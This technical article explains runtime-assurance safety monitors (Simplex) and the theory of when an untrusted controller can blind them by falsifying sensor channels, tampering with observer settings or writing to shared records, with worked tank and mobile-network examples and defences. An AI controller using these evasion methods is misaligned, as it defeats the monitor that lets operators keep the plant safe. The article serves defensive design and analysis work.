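# Blinding a safety monitor by manipulating sensors and state estimates

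## How a safety monitor decides when to take over

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a machine safe while an unverified controller runs it. The controller may be a neural network, a large body of control software or a human pilot. Engineers add two simpler parts that they can verify, a fallback and a monitor. The fallback is a plain controller that can bring the machine back from danger but does little else. The monitor tracks the machine's condition and hands control to the fallback when danger is near. Because the unverified controller needs no proof of safety, its owners can replace or retrain it without repeating the verification.

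The guarantee is about the machine's real condition, which a monitor can only infer from sensor readings and from estimates that software computes from them. If the unverified controller can influence those readings or estimates, a dangerous condition may look safe, and the fallback then never takes over. Research on the security of physical control systems offers defences against false readings, each with its own assumptions about who can falsify what. Those assumptions are less likely to hold for a controller inside the loop than for an outside intruder, because the controller also chooses what the machine does next.

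### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, first developed to let engineers safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they were running. Factories had the same need. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that left a proven improvement uninstalled because the last change to its control code had stopped production. They proposed letting new software run the process while a trusted safety unit stood ready to take over. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps balanced upright, and invited audience members to put bugs into the control program; by their account, the bugs could not degrade the control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control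 system upgrades*, worked out the control questions and applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", as Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, generalized the idea to a system that switches between a high-performance part and a high-assurance part.

A storage tank will serve as the running example. The tank is the plant, meaning the physical process under control, and it is unsafe at a level of 10 m. An untrusted controller sets the inlet valve and tries to get as much through the site as it can. The fallback only closes the inlet. Several gauges measure the level, and the monitor has its trigger at 8 m. Once a minute the system goes through the same steps:

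1. The gauges measure the level and send their readings over a data bus.
2. An estimator, which is a piece of software, combines the readings with past valve commands and a model of the tank. The result is the state estimate: how high the liquid stands and how fast it is rising.
3. The untrusted controller proposes a valve setting.
4. The monitor compares the estimated level with the trigger. At 8 m or below, the proposed setting goes through to the valve.
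5. Above 8 m, a switch disconnects the untrusted controller and the fallback closes the inlet.

Designs differ on when the untrusted controller regains control of the plant. Some return control as soon as the estimated state looks safe again, which can make the system switch rapidly between the two controllers. Others wait for a wider safety margin or for a human to approve.

Aircraft already use these same parts today. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) takes as its main example the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, where the human pilot is the unverified controller. The system decides when to take over by predicting the path its own recovery manoeuvre would follow and comparing that path with a stored terrain map. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft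 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) puts a Simplex monitor around a learned controller on a physical robot. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, under a tenth of the time available in each control cycle.

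A safety filter is similar to Simplex, but it changes the proposed command as little as possible instead of replacing it. It depends on the state estimate in the same way.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

A plant's state is the list of quantities that, together with future commands, determine what it will do next. The tank's state is its level and rate of inflow. Three sets of states matter to the monitor.

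The safe set contains every state that violates no safety limit at this moment: all states with the level under 10 m. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe from now on. The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge, here those at or below 8 m. Each must lie inside the one before, so that trigger ⊆ recoverable ⊆ safe. (The vocabulary varies. Hobbs and colleagues call the first of these the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for states that stay within it under a given controller.)

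A system can be in a state where nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time however hard it brakes. In their simplified version, with units that make the strongest braking equal to 1, a car at distance *d* from the wall can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*d*.

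As with the wall, the fallback for the tank can start too late. Suppose full inflow raises the level by 0.5 m a minute, and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close, with the flow falling steadily as it does. The level then rises another 0.5 m after the fallback takes over. A tank at 9.7 m under full inflow is therefore inside the safe set but outside the recoverable set, because it will pass 10 m whatever the fallback does. With the inlet already shut, a tank at the same level is recoverable. The monitor therefore needs to know more than the level, and it will act too late if it waits for the safety limit itself. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a single-author study of learned controllers in mobile phone networks, Al-Eryani (2026) calls confusing these two sets a common error in applied work.

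The gap between the two sets depends on how strong the fallback is. In Al-Eryani's model, a deviation from the target grows by a factor ρ at each step if nothing corrects it. At the edge of the safe set, where the deviation is x_max, one step adds (ρ − 1)·x_max. If the fallback's largest correction is smaller than that, it cannot keep the plant from leaving the safe set, so there are some safe states from which it cannot recover. He also requires the fallback to have more power over the plant than the untrusted controller, because otherwise it could not undo that controller's actions.

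The trigger set has to be smaller still because the monitor only checks the state at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a common rule, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest change the plant can undergo in one control period and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. Returning control requires several times that margin, which stops the system from rapidly switching back and forth. In the tank, the largest change in a minute is 0.5 m. Another 0.5 m flows in while the valve closes, so a monitor with perfect readings could place its trigger just under 9 m. A trigger at 8 m leaves about a metre for errors in the estimate.

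### Observers and residual alarms

Why estimate at all, when there are gauges? Gauges are noisy, and some quantities that matter may have no sensor. Control engineers therefore use an observer, a program that runs a model of the plant alongside the plant and keeps correcting it. A standard linear model has the form

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + v_k$$

where *x* is the state at step *k*, *u* the command, *y* the readings, and *w* and *v* small disturbances. The matrix *A* describes how the plant evolves by itself, *B* how commands affect it, and *C* how the sensors pick up the state. The observer first predicts the new state from its last estimate and the last command. It then corrects the prediction:

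$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^{\text{pred}} + L\,\bigl(y_k - C\hat{x}_k^{\text{pred}}\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the residual, the actual reading minus the one the model predicted. The gain *L* sets the fraction of the residual that the observer adds to its prediction. Suppose the last estimate of the level was 7.00 m and the valve setting should have added 0.30 m, so the prediction is 7.30 m. If the gauge reads 7.40 m, the residual is 0.10 m. With a gain of 0.5, the new estimate is 7.35 m. A gain near 1 would put the estimate close to the gauge reading, and a gain near 0 would keep it close to the prediction.

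The residual is also the usual test for broken sensors. The system raises an alarm if the residual grows larger than noise can plausibly explain, but the threshold is hard to set. If residuals from normally working sensors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, a threshold of three standard deviations (0.15 m) produces about four false alarms a day with one reading a minute. A threshold of four standard deviations produces about one every eleven days. Operators understandably push for the higher threshold. Hobbs and colleagues recount that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

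The alarm checks whether the sensor readings agree with the model's predictions. It does not measure how far the state estimate is from the true state, which is unavailable to the control loop. The predictions are computed from earlier readings and past commands, so any errors in those carry over. A faulty sensor usually disagrees with the model eventually, but the alarm cannot detect false readings that an attacker has chosen to match the predictions.

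Hobbs and colleagues describe further checks on a monitor's inputs. Software can look for missing "heartbeat" signals from components, for stale data, and for values outside a reasonable range. These checks catch faults well, but designers must still decide how the monitor should respond to a fault. The F-16 system's requirements forbid an automatic recovery while any subsystem that supports it has failed. That is sensible when a pilot is flying, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. If an untrusted controller were flying, the same rule would mean that a sensor fault removes the supervision.

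### What the classical guarantee assumes

In the safety argument for Simplex, the untrusted controller can act only while the plant's true state is in the trigger set. The margin ensures that one step cannot carry the true state out of the recoverable set, and from anywhere in that set the fallback keeps the plant safe.

Both the founding and later papers assume, more or less openly, that the monitor has accurate information about the plant's state. Sha and colleagues assume that the plant's states are observable, meaning that they can be worked out from its outputs. Mehmood and colleagues, in their example of a flock of robots, assume that each robot accurately senses its neighbours' positions and velocities. Hobbs and colleagues define the assurance mechanism as a function of the state and the proposed command. To account for uncertainty, they add disturbances to the plant's motion but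 still use the exact state in the calculation. Al-Eryani claims that every statement of the guarantee he knows of assumes either the true state or an estimate whose error is bounded and random. His claim is hard to confirm for the whole literature, but the three papers above fit it.

Bounded error does no harm if the margin covers it, and in the tank the margin covers any error under 1 m. If the estimate is at most 8 m, the true level is below 9 m, and a minute later it is below 9.5 m. If the level has passed 9 m by then, the estimate must exceed 8 m, so the fallback takes over and the level stops short of 10 m. Random error allows a weaker guarantee. If tests show how often a monitor misses a danger and how late it tends to react, an engineer can calculate the risk of failure over a given period. Al-Eryani credits earlier work by Kaczmarek with a bound of this kind.

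Neither approach protects against an attacker. A gauge that an attacker can manipulate may be accurate for years and then wrong by three metres when it matters. We therefore can't estimate an error rate from its history, and any safety margin that leaves the tank usable may be too narrow.

### How a controller could influence the monitor's picture

The most direct way to blind a monitor is to manipulate the sensor or its surroundings. A fast inflow can raise foam under a gauge that measures by echo, and the gauge then reports the level of the foam instead of the liquid. Al-Eryani gives the example of a telephone handset that accurately reports a radio condition its owner deliberately created. Every cryptographic check passes because nobody has forged anything, and authentication establishes only where a reading came from.

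The reading may also change on the data bus. Authentication does help here, as does keeping the untrusted controller off the bus. Sha and colleagues' design already took the second approach, letting the application software communicate with the outside only through the safety unit, which might also handle device input and output. Recent prototypes enforce a similar separation in hardware.

Write access to the gain, model, calibration tables or alarm threshold in the observer's software also gives influence over the estimate, even if every gauge is accurate. With a gain of zero, for example, the gauge readings have no effect on the estimate. The controller can also influence the estimate indirectly, because some plants refit their models to recent operating data, and the controller's behaviour produces much of that data.

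The last route is through shared records. Monitors often rely on stored information as well as live readings, such as a terrain map, a maintenance log, an inventory of what went into the tank, or messages from other programs. If the controller can write to a record that the monitor later reads, the two are no longer independent. This matters most when the monitor has no physical sensor to use instead.

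The 1995 design accounted for malice, within limits. In its version with three computers, the two that were not in control checked the one that was and could vote it out. Sha and colleagues state that the group tolerates "malicious attempts confined within one computer". Each controller could sample the plant independently, so a hostile program on one machine is harmless to the group as long as it cannot alter the other two machines' measurements.

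### Three adversaries

Al-Eryani distinguishes three adversaries that people discussing such systems tend to conflate. They are easiest to tell apart in the model above if the readings include a term *a* for whatever an adversary adds: *y* = *Cx* + *v* + *a*.

The truthful adversary changes real conditions without falsifying the sensor readings, so it moves *x* and leaves *a* at zero. One example is a controller that opens the inlet and fills the tank as fast as it can. Simplex was built for this case. The gauges show the rising level, the monitor switches to the fallback at 8 m, and the fallback works as intended. Whether a case belongs here depends on what the reading is supposed to measure. If a gauge measures the top of the foam but the monitor uses the reading as the liquid level, the difference counts as *a*.

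The infrastructure adversary alters the plant or the measurement system, and so changes the matrices *A*, *B* or *C*. Suppose the inlet valve now needs eight minutes to close. The level then rises by 2 m after the switch, so a monitor that acts just above 8 m is too late even if its readings are flawless. The recoverable set has shrunk, but the monitor still uses the old one. Accidents can have the same effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical failures may change a system's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Al-Eryani's results do not extend to this adversary.

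A channel adversary falsifies some of the readings but does not tamper with the plant or the remaining sensors. A channel is one source of data for the monitor, such as a single gauge. The adversary controls a fixed set of at most *q* channels, can put any values on them, and also influences what the untrusted controller does. In the tank, it could drive the level towards 10 m while two of the gauges still show 7 m. The other gauges show the true level, but the monitor is not told which ones they are. Whether it can identify them depends on how much the uncorrupted gauges reveal together, a property that control theorists call sparse observability.

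## Theory: when corrupted readings make the switching decision impossible

Suppose that at most one of the tank's gauges is false, and ignore noise for now. With three gauges, the monitor can always recover the level. If they read 7 m, 11 m and 11 m, the level is 11 m, because a level of 7 m would mean that two gauges were false. With only two gauges, readings of 7 m and 11 m fit two situations. The level could be 7 m with the second gauge false, in which case the controller should keep running. It could also be 11 m, which is past the safety limit, with the first gauge false, in which case the fallback should already have taken over. No computation can distinguish the two situations, because both produce the same readings.

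The two-gauge monitor can at least detect the conflict. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that a monitor can detect up to *q* false channels if the state can still be determined after any *q* channels are removed. Two gauges meet this condition for *q* = 1, since either gauge gives the level by itself. But detecting a conflict is not enough to decide whether to switch. If the monitor closed the inlet at every disagreement, anyone who controlled one gauge could stop the plant at will.

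*Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) points out that when sensors are noisy, a simple majority vote no longer works even in the three-gauge case, because two good sensors rarely agree exactly. Its method runs a separate estimator for each pair of sensors and checks over a long window whether the residuals are small enough to be explained by noise alone. If the window is long enough, the method's average error is no larger than that of an ordinary estimator using the least informative pair.

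### Sparse observability and the 2q condition

Most plants have several state variables, and a single sensor may reveal only some of them. Control engineers call a plant observable from a set of channels if enough steps of readings on those channels determine its state. Commands also affect the readings, but an estimator that has the commands can subtract their effect, leaving *Cx* at the first step, *CAx* at the second, *CA*²*x* at the third and so on. The plant is observable if no non-zero state *z* makes all these terms zero.

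Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a plant *k*-sparse observable if it remains observable after the loss of any *k* channels. The tank with three gauges is 2-sparse observable, because any one gauge gives the level and its successive readings give the rate of inflow. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that noiseless readings determine the state despite *q* false channels if and only if the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable.

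The condition involves 2*q* channels, even though at most *q* are false, because it must rule out a second state that also fits the readings. Suppose two states, *x* and *x*′, both fit, each with its own set of at most *q* false channels. Any channel outside both sets must give the same readings for *x* as for *x*′, so the difference *z* = *x* − *x*′ contributes nothing to its readings. The two sets together contain at most 2*q* channels. If the plant is still observable without them, *z* must be zero, and the two states are the same.

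The argument also works in reverse. Suppose some non-zero *z* appears on only 2*q* channels, and split these into two groups of *q*. If the adversary removes *z*'s contribution from the first group, the readings fit the state *x* − *z* with the second group false just as well as they fit the true state *x* with the first group false.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, had already given the condition in a form that counts channels:

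$$\bigl|\operatorname{supp}(Cz)\cup\operatorname{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\bigr| > 2q \quad \text{for every } z\neq 0$$

Here supp is the set of channels on which a vector is non-zero, and *T* is the number of steps. Any difference between two states must show up on more than 2*q* channels within those *T* steps. As they note, error-correcting codes rely on the same condition. If any two codewords differ in more than 2*q* places, a word with *q* errors is still closer to the original than to any other codeword.

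Under this condition, no method can recover the state once half the sensors are false, because removing 2*q* channels leaves none. A monitor with too little redundancy can only narrow the state down to a consistent set, which contains every state compatible with the readings if at most *q* channels are false. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases. If the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable, the set contains only the true state. If the plant is *q*-sparse observable but no more, the set is finite, as with the two gauges, where it contains 7 m and 11 m. If the plant is not even *q*-sparse observable, the set can be infinite. For example, a tank with a single gauge that may be false could be at any level.

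### The theorem for a switching monitor

These results concern recovery of the state. In October 2026 Al-Eryani asked a different question: when can a Simplex monitor still make its switching decision? His first theorem has five hypotheses:

- The readings contain no noise.
- The monitor and the switch act without delay.
- The adversary is the channel adversary described earlier, with control of at most *q* channels.
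- If there is a hidden direction, meaning a non-zero *z* that appears on at most 2*q* channels, the controller can drive the plant along it and out of the safe set with commands that stay within its limits.
- The monitor hands control to the fallback only once the state has left the trigger set.

Under these hypotheses, the monitor keeps the plant safe against every such adversary if and only if the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable.

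The last hypothesis matters most. Without it, a monitor could always keep the plant safe by running the fallback permanently, or by switching whenever any state in the consistent set looks dangerous, but it could then interrupt a controller that was working correctly. The theorem gives the conditions under which a monitor can keep the plant safe without such interruptions.

One half of the proof covers plants that are 2*q*-sparse observable. The monitor can then compute the true state from the readings and compare it with the trigger set, so the classical Simplex argument applies. Strictly, this half needs a condition that Al-Eryani doesn't list, because the recovery result he cites, by Fawzi and colleagues, assumes a plant with no unknown influences, and his model includes the disturbance *w*. If *w* is small, the error it causes in the estimate is bounded, and the safety margin can cover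 it.

The other half constructs a case that defeats the monitor. If the plant is not 2*q*-sparse observable, it has a hidden direction *z*, and the channels on which *z* appears split into two groups, Γ₁ and Γ₂, of at most *q* each. The adversary controls Γ₁. Take a harmless course of the plant, *x*^ben, that stays inside the trigger set throughout, and let the true state differ from it by a multiple α of the hidden direction:

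$$x_k = x_k^{\text{ben}} + \alpha A^k z, \qquad a_k = -\bigl(\alpha C A^k z\bigr)\big|_{\Gamma_1}$$

The falsification *a* cancels the trace of *z* on the channels in Γ₁. The readings are then

$$y_k = Cx_k + a_k = Cx_k^{\text{ben}} + \bigl(\alpha C A^k z\bigr)\big|_{\Gamma_2}$$

The harmless course would produce exactly these readings if an adversary had falsified Γ₂ instead. In the harmless case the state is inside the trigger set, so a monitor of the assumed kind does not switch. It receives the same readings in the true case, so it does not switch there either. With a large enough α, the true state leaves the safe set while the untrusted controller is still active.

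In the two-gauge tank, the harmless course is a level of 7 m and the true level is 11 m, a difference of 4 m. The adversary controls only the first gauge, so the second correctly reads 11 m. The monitor still can't determine the true level, because it can't rule out that the second gauge is the false one. For the same reason, an adversary needs to control only half of the channels on which the hidden direction appears.

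Al-Eryani applied the construction to a simulated mobile network with six cells in a ring. The state is each cell's load relative to its target, scaled so that a deviation of 1 means overload. Load that one cell sheds moves to its neighbours. Six channels carry load figures from handset reports, which someone with enough phones can influence, and two carry counters that the base stations compute themselves. This network tolerates one false channel. With two false channels, a monitor that accepted the harmless explanation never switched in 30 steps, although the network was overloaded from step 16.

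The hidden direction there appears on four channels. A pattern of load can leave the other channels unaffected. For example, suppose cells 1 and 4 are overloaded and cells 2 and 5 are underloaded, all by the same amount. Cells 3 and 6 each have one overloaded and one underloaded neighbour, so the effects on them cancel. If the two counters are in cells 3 and 6, they register nothing unusual, however large the imbalance grows.

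### Safety conditions that need only part of the state

A monitor only needs to determine whether the plant is on the safe side of a limit, and that limit may depend on a few quantities rather than the whole state. Al-Eryani uses a matrix *H* to pick out those quantities and defines the plant as safe when no entry of *Hx* exceeds *x*_max in size. His second theorem keeps the other hypotheses but replaces 2*q*-sparse observability with the weaker condition that *Hz* must be zero for any direction *z* that becomes invisible when some 2*q* channels are lost. Any two states in the consistent set differ by such a direction, so they give the same *Hx*, and the monitor reaches the same decision whichever one is true.

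How much this helps depends on the safety condition. For the six-cell network, he calculated the largest number of false channels that each condition allows, which he calls the tolerable budget:

| The safety condition covers | Tolerable budget |
|---|---|
| all six cells | 1 |
| one cell | 2 |
| two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| three neighbouring cells | 1 |
| three alternating cells | 1 |
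| the total load | 3 |

The total does best because hidden patterns like the one above only move load from cell to cell. They don't change the sum, so missing them doesn't affect a monitor of the total. A ring with counters in cells 3 and 6 reproduces all the values in the table, but only if the conditions on one cell and on two opposite cells apply to the cells with counters. A condition on cell 1 alone would gain nothing, because the pattern above overloads cell 1 and neither counter detects it.

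Al-Eryani repeated the calculation for 32 simulated networks of different shapes. A condition on the total load raised the budget in 78 percent of them, and a condition on one cell raised it in 56 percent. Neither condition raised the budget in networks shaped like a one-way chain.

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example of the same effect, a vehicle moving on a plane with two sensors for each position coordinate and two for each component of velocity. If one sensor may be false and the two sensors for a coordinate disagree, the vehicle's position is uncertain. A speed limit can still be enforced, because successive position readings give the velocity even without the velocity sensors, and no single false sensor can hide it.

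But engineers cannot choose the safety condition just to get a larger budget. An operator who limits only the total load accepts that individual cells may overload, and a speed limit does not keep a vehicle away from a wall.

### Channels that the adversary cannot reach

The 2*q* condition assumes that any channel could be false, but engineers often know in advance which channels can be manipulated. When they do, the condition has to hold only for losses among those untrusted channels. In the six-cell network, for example, the owner of a phone can distort handset reports but cannot write to a counter inside the base station.

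This leads to a jump in the budget that Al-Eryani calls the confinement threshold. If the trusted channels determine the state by themselves, the monitor can ignore all the untrusted channels, so every one of them may be false at once. With two counters on opposite sides of the ring, the trusted channels cannot determine the state, and the budget stays at 1. With three counters they can, and the budget rises to 6, the full number of handset channels, if only handset reports can be false. If any channel could be false, the budget would be 2.

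The principle is obvious for the tank, because one gauge that the controller cannot influence gives the level regardless of the other readings. It is less obvious in a plant with many coupled variables, where engineers can use the calculation to check a design before building it. Al-Eryani acknowledges that his reference network, which has two counters, fails this check. A monitor that reads only messages from other agents has no trusted channel, so its budget is zero.

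The position of trusted sensors can matter more than their number. He found that two counters in neighbouring cells gave a budget of 2, while two on opposite sides gave 1. The two cells that the hidden pattern leaves undisturbed always lie opposite each other, so opposite counters can both miss it, while one of two neighbouring counters must register it. Two neighbouring counters on this ring are enough to determine the whole state. The figure of three trusted channels therefore applies to the spread-out arrangement he tested and is not a minimum for the ring. His own search for the best placement also needed only two.

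In general, the designer has to choose the fewest sensors such that every possible hidden pattern disturbs at least one of them. This is a minimum hitting set problem, which has no known efficient exact solution. Adding the most useful sensor at each step found the optimum in all five cases that Al-Eryani tried. He warns against generalising the result for neighbouring cells, because it may reverse on another network.

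The budget can also be hard to compute. The direct method tests every set of 2*q* channels, and the number of sets grows very quickly with the size of the plant. A faster test uses the plant's modes, the patterns that keep their shape as the plant evolves. Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a version from earlier work, in which the plant is *k*-sparse observable if every mode registers on at least *k* + 1 sensors. Al-Eryani uses a related method, which took about three minutes for a simulated network of 500 cells and 503 channels. The direct method would need roughly 10¹⁴⁹ tests for the same network.

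Even with a large budget, the monitor may not find the true state in time, because recovering it from corrupted readings is intractable in the worst case. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, speed up the search by combining a logic solver, which proposes sets of false sensors, with a numerical check of each proposal. In their simulations, this was about ten times faster than alternative methods. The decoder in Al-Eryani's simulations tries every possible set of false channels, and he says it is too slow for the control loop he studies.

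### What changes under other hypotheses

The division into trusted and untrusted channels is crude. A base station may honestly compute an average from handset reports that someone has manipulated. Nobody has forged the average, but it isn't trustworthy either. Al-Eryani therefore gives each channel an influence coefficient, a bound on how far the adversary can move its reading. A coefficient of zero describes a trusted channel and an infinite one describes a channel that the adversary can set freely. Finite influence acts like extra noise:

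$$\|H\delta\| \le \frac{2\,\|b+v\|}{\gamma}$$

Here δ is the difference between two states in the consistent set, *b* is the vector of finite influences, *v* is the noise, and γ measures how strongly differences in the safety quantities show up on the channels that the adversary cannot set freely. His reference network could keep running the learned controller as long as the adversary could shift each handset channel by at most about 0.13, on the scale where 1 means overload.

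A bound like this is often easier to justify than a count of false channels. If foam can shift a gauge's reading by at most 0.3 m, the tank's one-metre margin covers the error even when the controller produces the foam on purpose. The bound still needs justification, and Al-Eryani did not measure influence coefficients in a real network.

The reachability hypothesis can also fail, because the controller may be unable to drive the plant along a hidden direction. In the six-cell network, the hidden direction lay outside the controller's reachable states with one or two actuators and inside them with three or more. The hypothesis failed in 5 of 14 configurations. In those cases the attack in the proof does not work, but safety is still not guaranteed, because a disturbance might push the plant along the hidden direction.

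All these results also assume that the same channels give false readings throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend this by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state, and that an attacker has no reason to give up a sensor already taken. Their argument is reasonable for an intruder on a network but less convincing for a controller that disturbs sensors through the plant's own operation, since a change in flow might disturb one gauge now and another a minute later.

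*Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) warns that a changing set of false sensors defeats the estimators in the earlier work it cites. Al-Eryani reports that an adversary who switches between channels can defeat configurations that withstand one who keeps to the same channels, though the details are in a companion paper still in preparation. A plant has a stronger property, which *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (2020) calls one-step sparse observability, if the readings from a single instant still determine the state after any set of channels of a given size is removed. If this holds for 2*q* channels and there is no noise, the monitor can work out the state from each instant's readings alone, so it doesn't matter which channels were false earlier.

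Another gap in the proof is that it compares two states only by their readings. A monitor that knew the tank's starting level for certain and kept its own record of every valve setting could calculate the present level without any gauge, and a false reading of 7 m would conflict with that calculation. In Al-Eryani's construction, the controller drives the plant out of the safe set with real commands, which would appear in such a record. His proof that 2*q*-sparse observability is necessary therefore does not cover this monitor.

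The protection wears off because unmeasured disturbances accumulate. In the simulated network used for the attack, an error can grow by nearly half at each step. The record must also match the commands that reached the plant. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) introduces sparse strong observability, a counterpart of sparse observability for cases where both commands and readings may be false.

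### How fragile the computed budget is

A designer rarely knows the matrices *A* and *C* exactly and must estimate them from data. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from his own simulated network, with an error of about 0.14 percent in *A*. The computed budget rose from 1 to 3, although the network had not changed.

The hidden pattern causes the jump. Its effects on cells 3 and 6 cancel only if the ring is perfectly symmetric. A fitted model is slightly asymmetric, so the pattern leaves a faint trace in those cells. An exact test counts any trace as visible, but real measurement noise would hide this one. The error is dangerous because a designer who trusted the fitted model would expect the monitor to withstand three false channels when it can withstand only one.

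A more stable quantity is the margin

$$\gamma_k = \min_{|\Gamma|=k}\ \sigma_{\min}\bigl(O(A, C_{\Gamma^c})\bigr)$$

where *O* stacks the terms *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on for the channels that remain after the loss of the set Γ, and σ_min is the matrix's smallest singular value. In words, it is the weakest trace that any state difference of size 1 leaves after the worst possible loss of *k* channels. In the same fit, the margin for the loss of two channels moved only from 0.0757 to 0.0766. When Al-Eryani counted a direction as visible only if its margin was at least 0.001, the fitted model gave the correct budget of 1. He concludes that anyone who publishes a budget should also state the minimum margin behind it.

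This also limits how far the first theorem applies to real plants. The theorem is exact only without noise, and in that setting the budget may depend on a perfect symmetry that no real network has. With noise, the size of the margin relative to the noise matters more than whether the margin is exactly zero. Al-Eryani has a separate theorem for the noisy case, about a monitor that considers every state in the consistent set.

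Imperfect knowledge also hinders the adversary, who needs an accurate model to cancel the trace of the hidden direction. In Al-Eryani's trials, the leftover trace exceeded the assumed noise level 92 percent of the time when the adversary's model had a 1 percent error, and 76 percent of the time when the error was 0.5 percent. A defender should not rely on such errors against a controller that has had months of operating the plant to learn how it behaves.

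### How new and how well supported the result is

Al-Eryani's paper is a single-author preprint. It uses a linearized model of a nonlinear, event-driven network, and the code is not yet public. Most of the budgets come from the one six-cell ring, and he stands by the mechanisms but not the particular integers. The proofs of the two theorems are short and use standard linear algebra, so a reader can check them by hand. It is less certain whether a given plant meets the theorems' hypotheses.

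Al-Eryani's claim to novelty holds only in a narrow sense. He writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has treated adversarial corruption of the monitor's own inputs in a runtime-assurance architecture. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) had already shown that false readings can make a safety filter accept unsafe commands. A 2024 paper by Tan and colleagues is even closer to his work. It requires that no direction invisible to some set of *p* − 2*q* channels, where *p* is the total number of channels, affects the safety quantities *Hx*, now or later. This is equivalent to the condition in Al-Eryani's second theorem, because a direction that is invisible to a set of channels stays invisible to them as the plant evolves. Under further assumptions, Tan and colleagues prove that the condition is enough for a working safety filter. Al-Eryani's reference list includes neither paper.

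Al-Eryani adds the converse for a switching monitor: without the condition, no monitor that waits for the state to leave the trigger set can guarantee safety. Fawzi and colleagues had already proved a related result, that if any controller can stabilize a plant despite false sensors, the plant's state can also be recovered from the readings. Al-Eryani describes his contribution as combining known parts and applying them to runtime assurance. The confinement threshold follows almost directly from the definitions, but designers can use it to test whether their trusted sensors are enough.

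## Theory: monitors that act on every state the readings allow

Al-Eryani's impossibility result concerns a monitor that switches to the fallback only once the state has left the trigger set. What Al-Eryani calls a set-valued monitor instead keeps track of every state consistent with the readings and switches as soon as any of them lies outside the trigger set.

In the tank with two gauges, at most one gauge is false, so readings of 7 m and 11 m leave two possible levels. Because 11 m is above the 8 m trigger, the fallback closes the inlet. If the level really has been rising, the switch to the fallback comes in time, because the accurate gauge passes 8 m when the liquid does. This holds whichever gauge is accurate, since the true level is always in the set of possible levels and so can't be above the highest one.

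The rule also closes the inlet when there is no danger. Suppose the tank is nearly empty, at 1 m, and an adversary makes one gauge read 11 m. The set then contains 1 m and 11 m, and the fallback takes over. A monitor with only these two gauges cannot avoid this, because a tank at 11 m could produce the same readings.

This is still better than switching at every disagreement. Readings of 3 m and 5 m conflict, but both levels are under 8 m, so the untrusted controller can keep running. To stop the plant, an adversary has to raise the false gauge's reading above 8 m without contradicting the model of the tank. A jump of 10 m in a minute would contradict the model and reveal which gauge is false.

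Averaging the possible states would not be safe. If the tank's level could be 5 m or 9.5 m, the average is 7.25 m, which is under the trigger although the tank may be at 9.5 m. Al-Eryani generated 4,000 random sets of possible states and found none in which the set-valued monitor did not act while the true state was outside the trigger set. A monitor that used the average did fail on the same sets. The set-valued monitor's result follows from its definition, so the test mainly checks his code.

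### Five monitors under one attack

Al-Eryani then ran five monitors against his attack on the six-cell network, with two false channels and no noise. A deviation of 1 again means overload. The first monitor acted on a single consistent state that the adversary chose. The second used least squares, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice. It finds the single estimate closest to all the readings together and makes no allowance for false ones. The third switched as soon as the consistent states disagreed. The last two were set-valued, but one used an out-of-date set.

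| Monitor | Switched to fallback | Largest deviation | Stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent state, chosen by the adversary | never | 52.9 | no |
| Least squares | step 14 | 0.770 | yes |
| Switches at any disagreement | step 5 | 0.228 | yes |
| Set-valued | step 13 | 0.580 | yes |
| Set-valued, out-of-date set | step 18 | 18.5 | no |

In both failures the network became overloaded at step 16, when the first monitor's estimate was too small by a factor of 65. The set-valued monitor let the untrusted controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that switched at any disagreement, and the deviation still peaked at little more than half the limit.

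Least squares also kept the network safe, but the attack was not designed to defeat it. The method combines false readings with true ones, so its estimate was too low but still rose. More heavily falsified readings could have kept the estimate low. In the two-gauge tank, least squares averages the two readings, so if the true level is 11 m and one gauge falsely reads 3 m, the estimate is 7 m.

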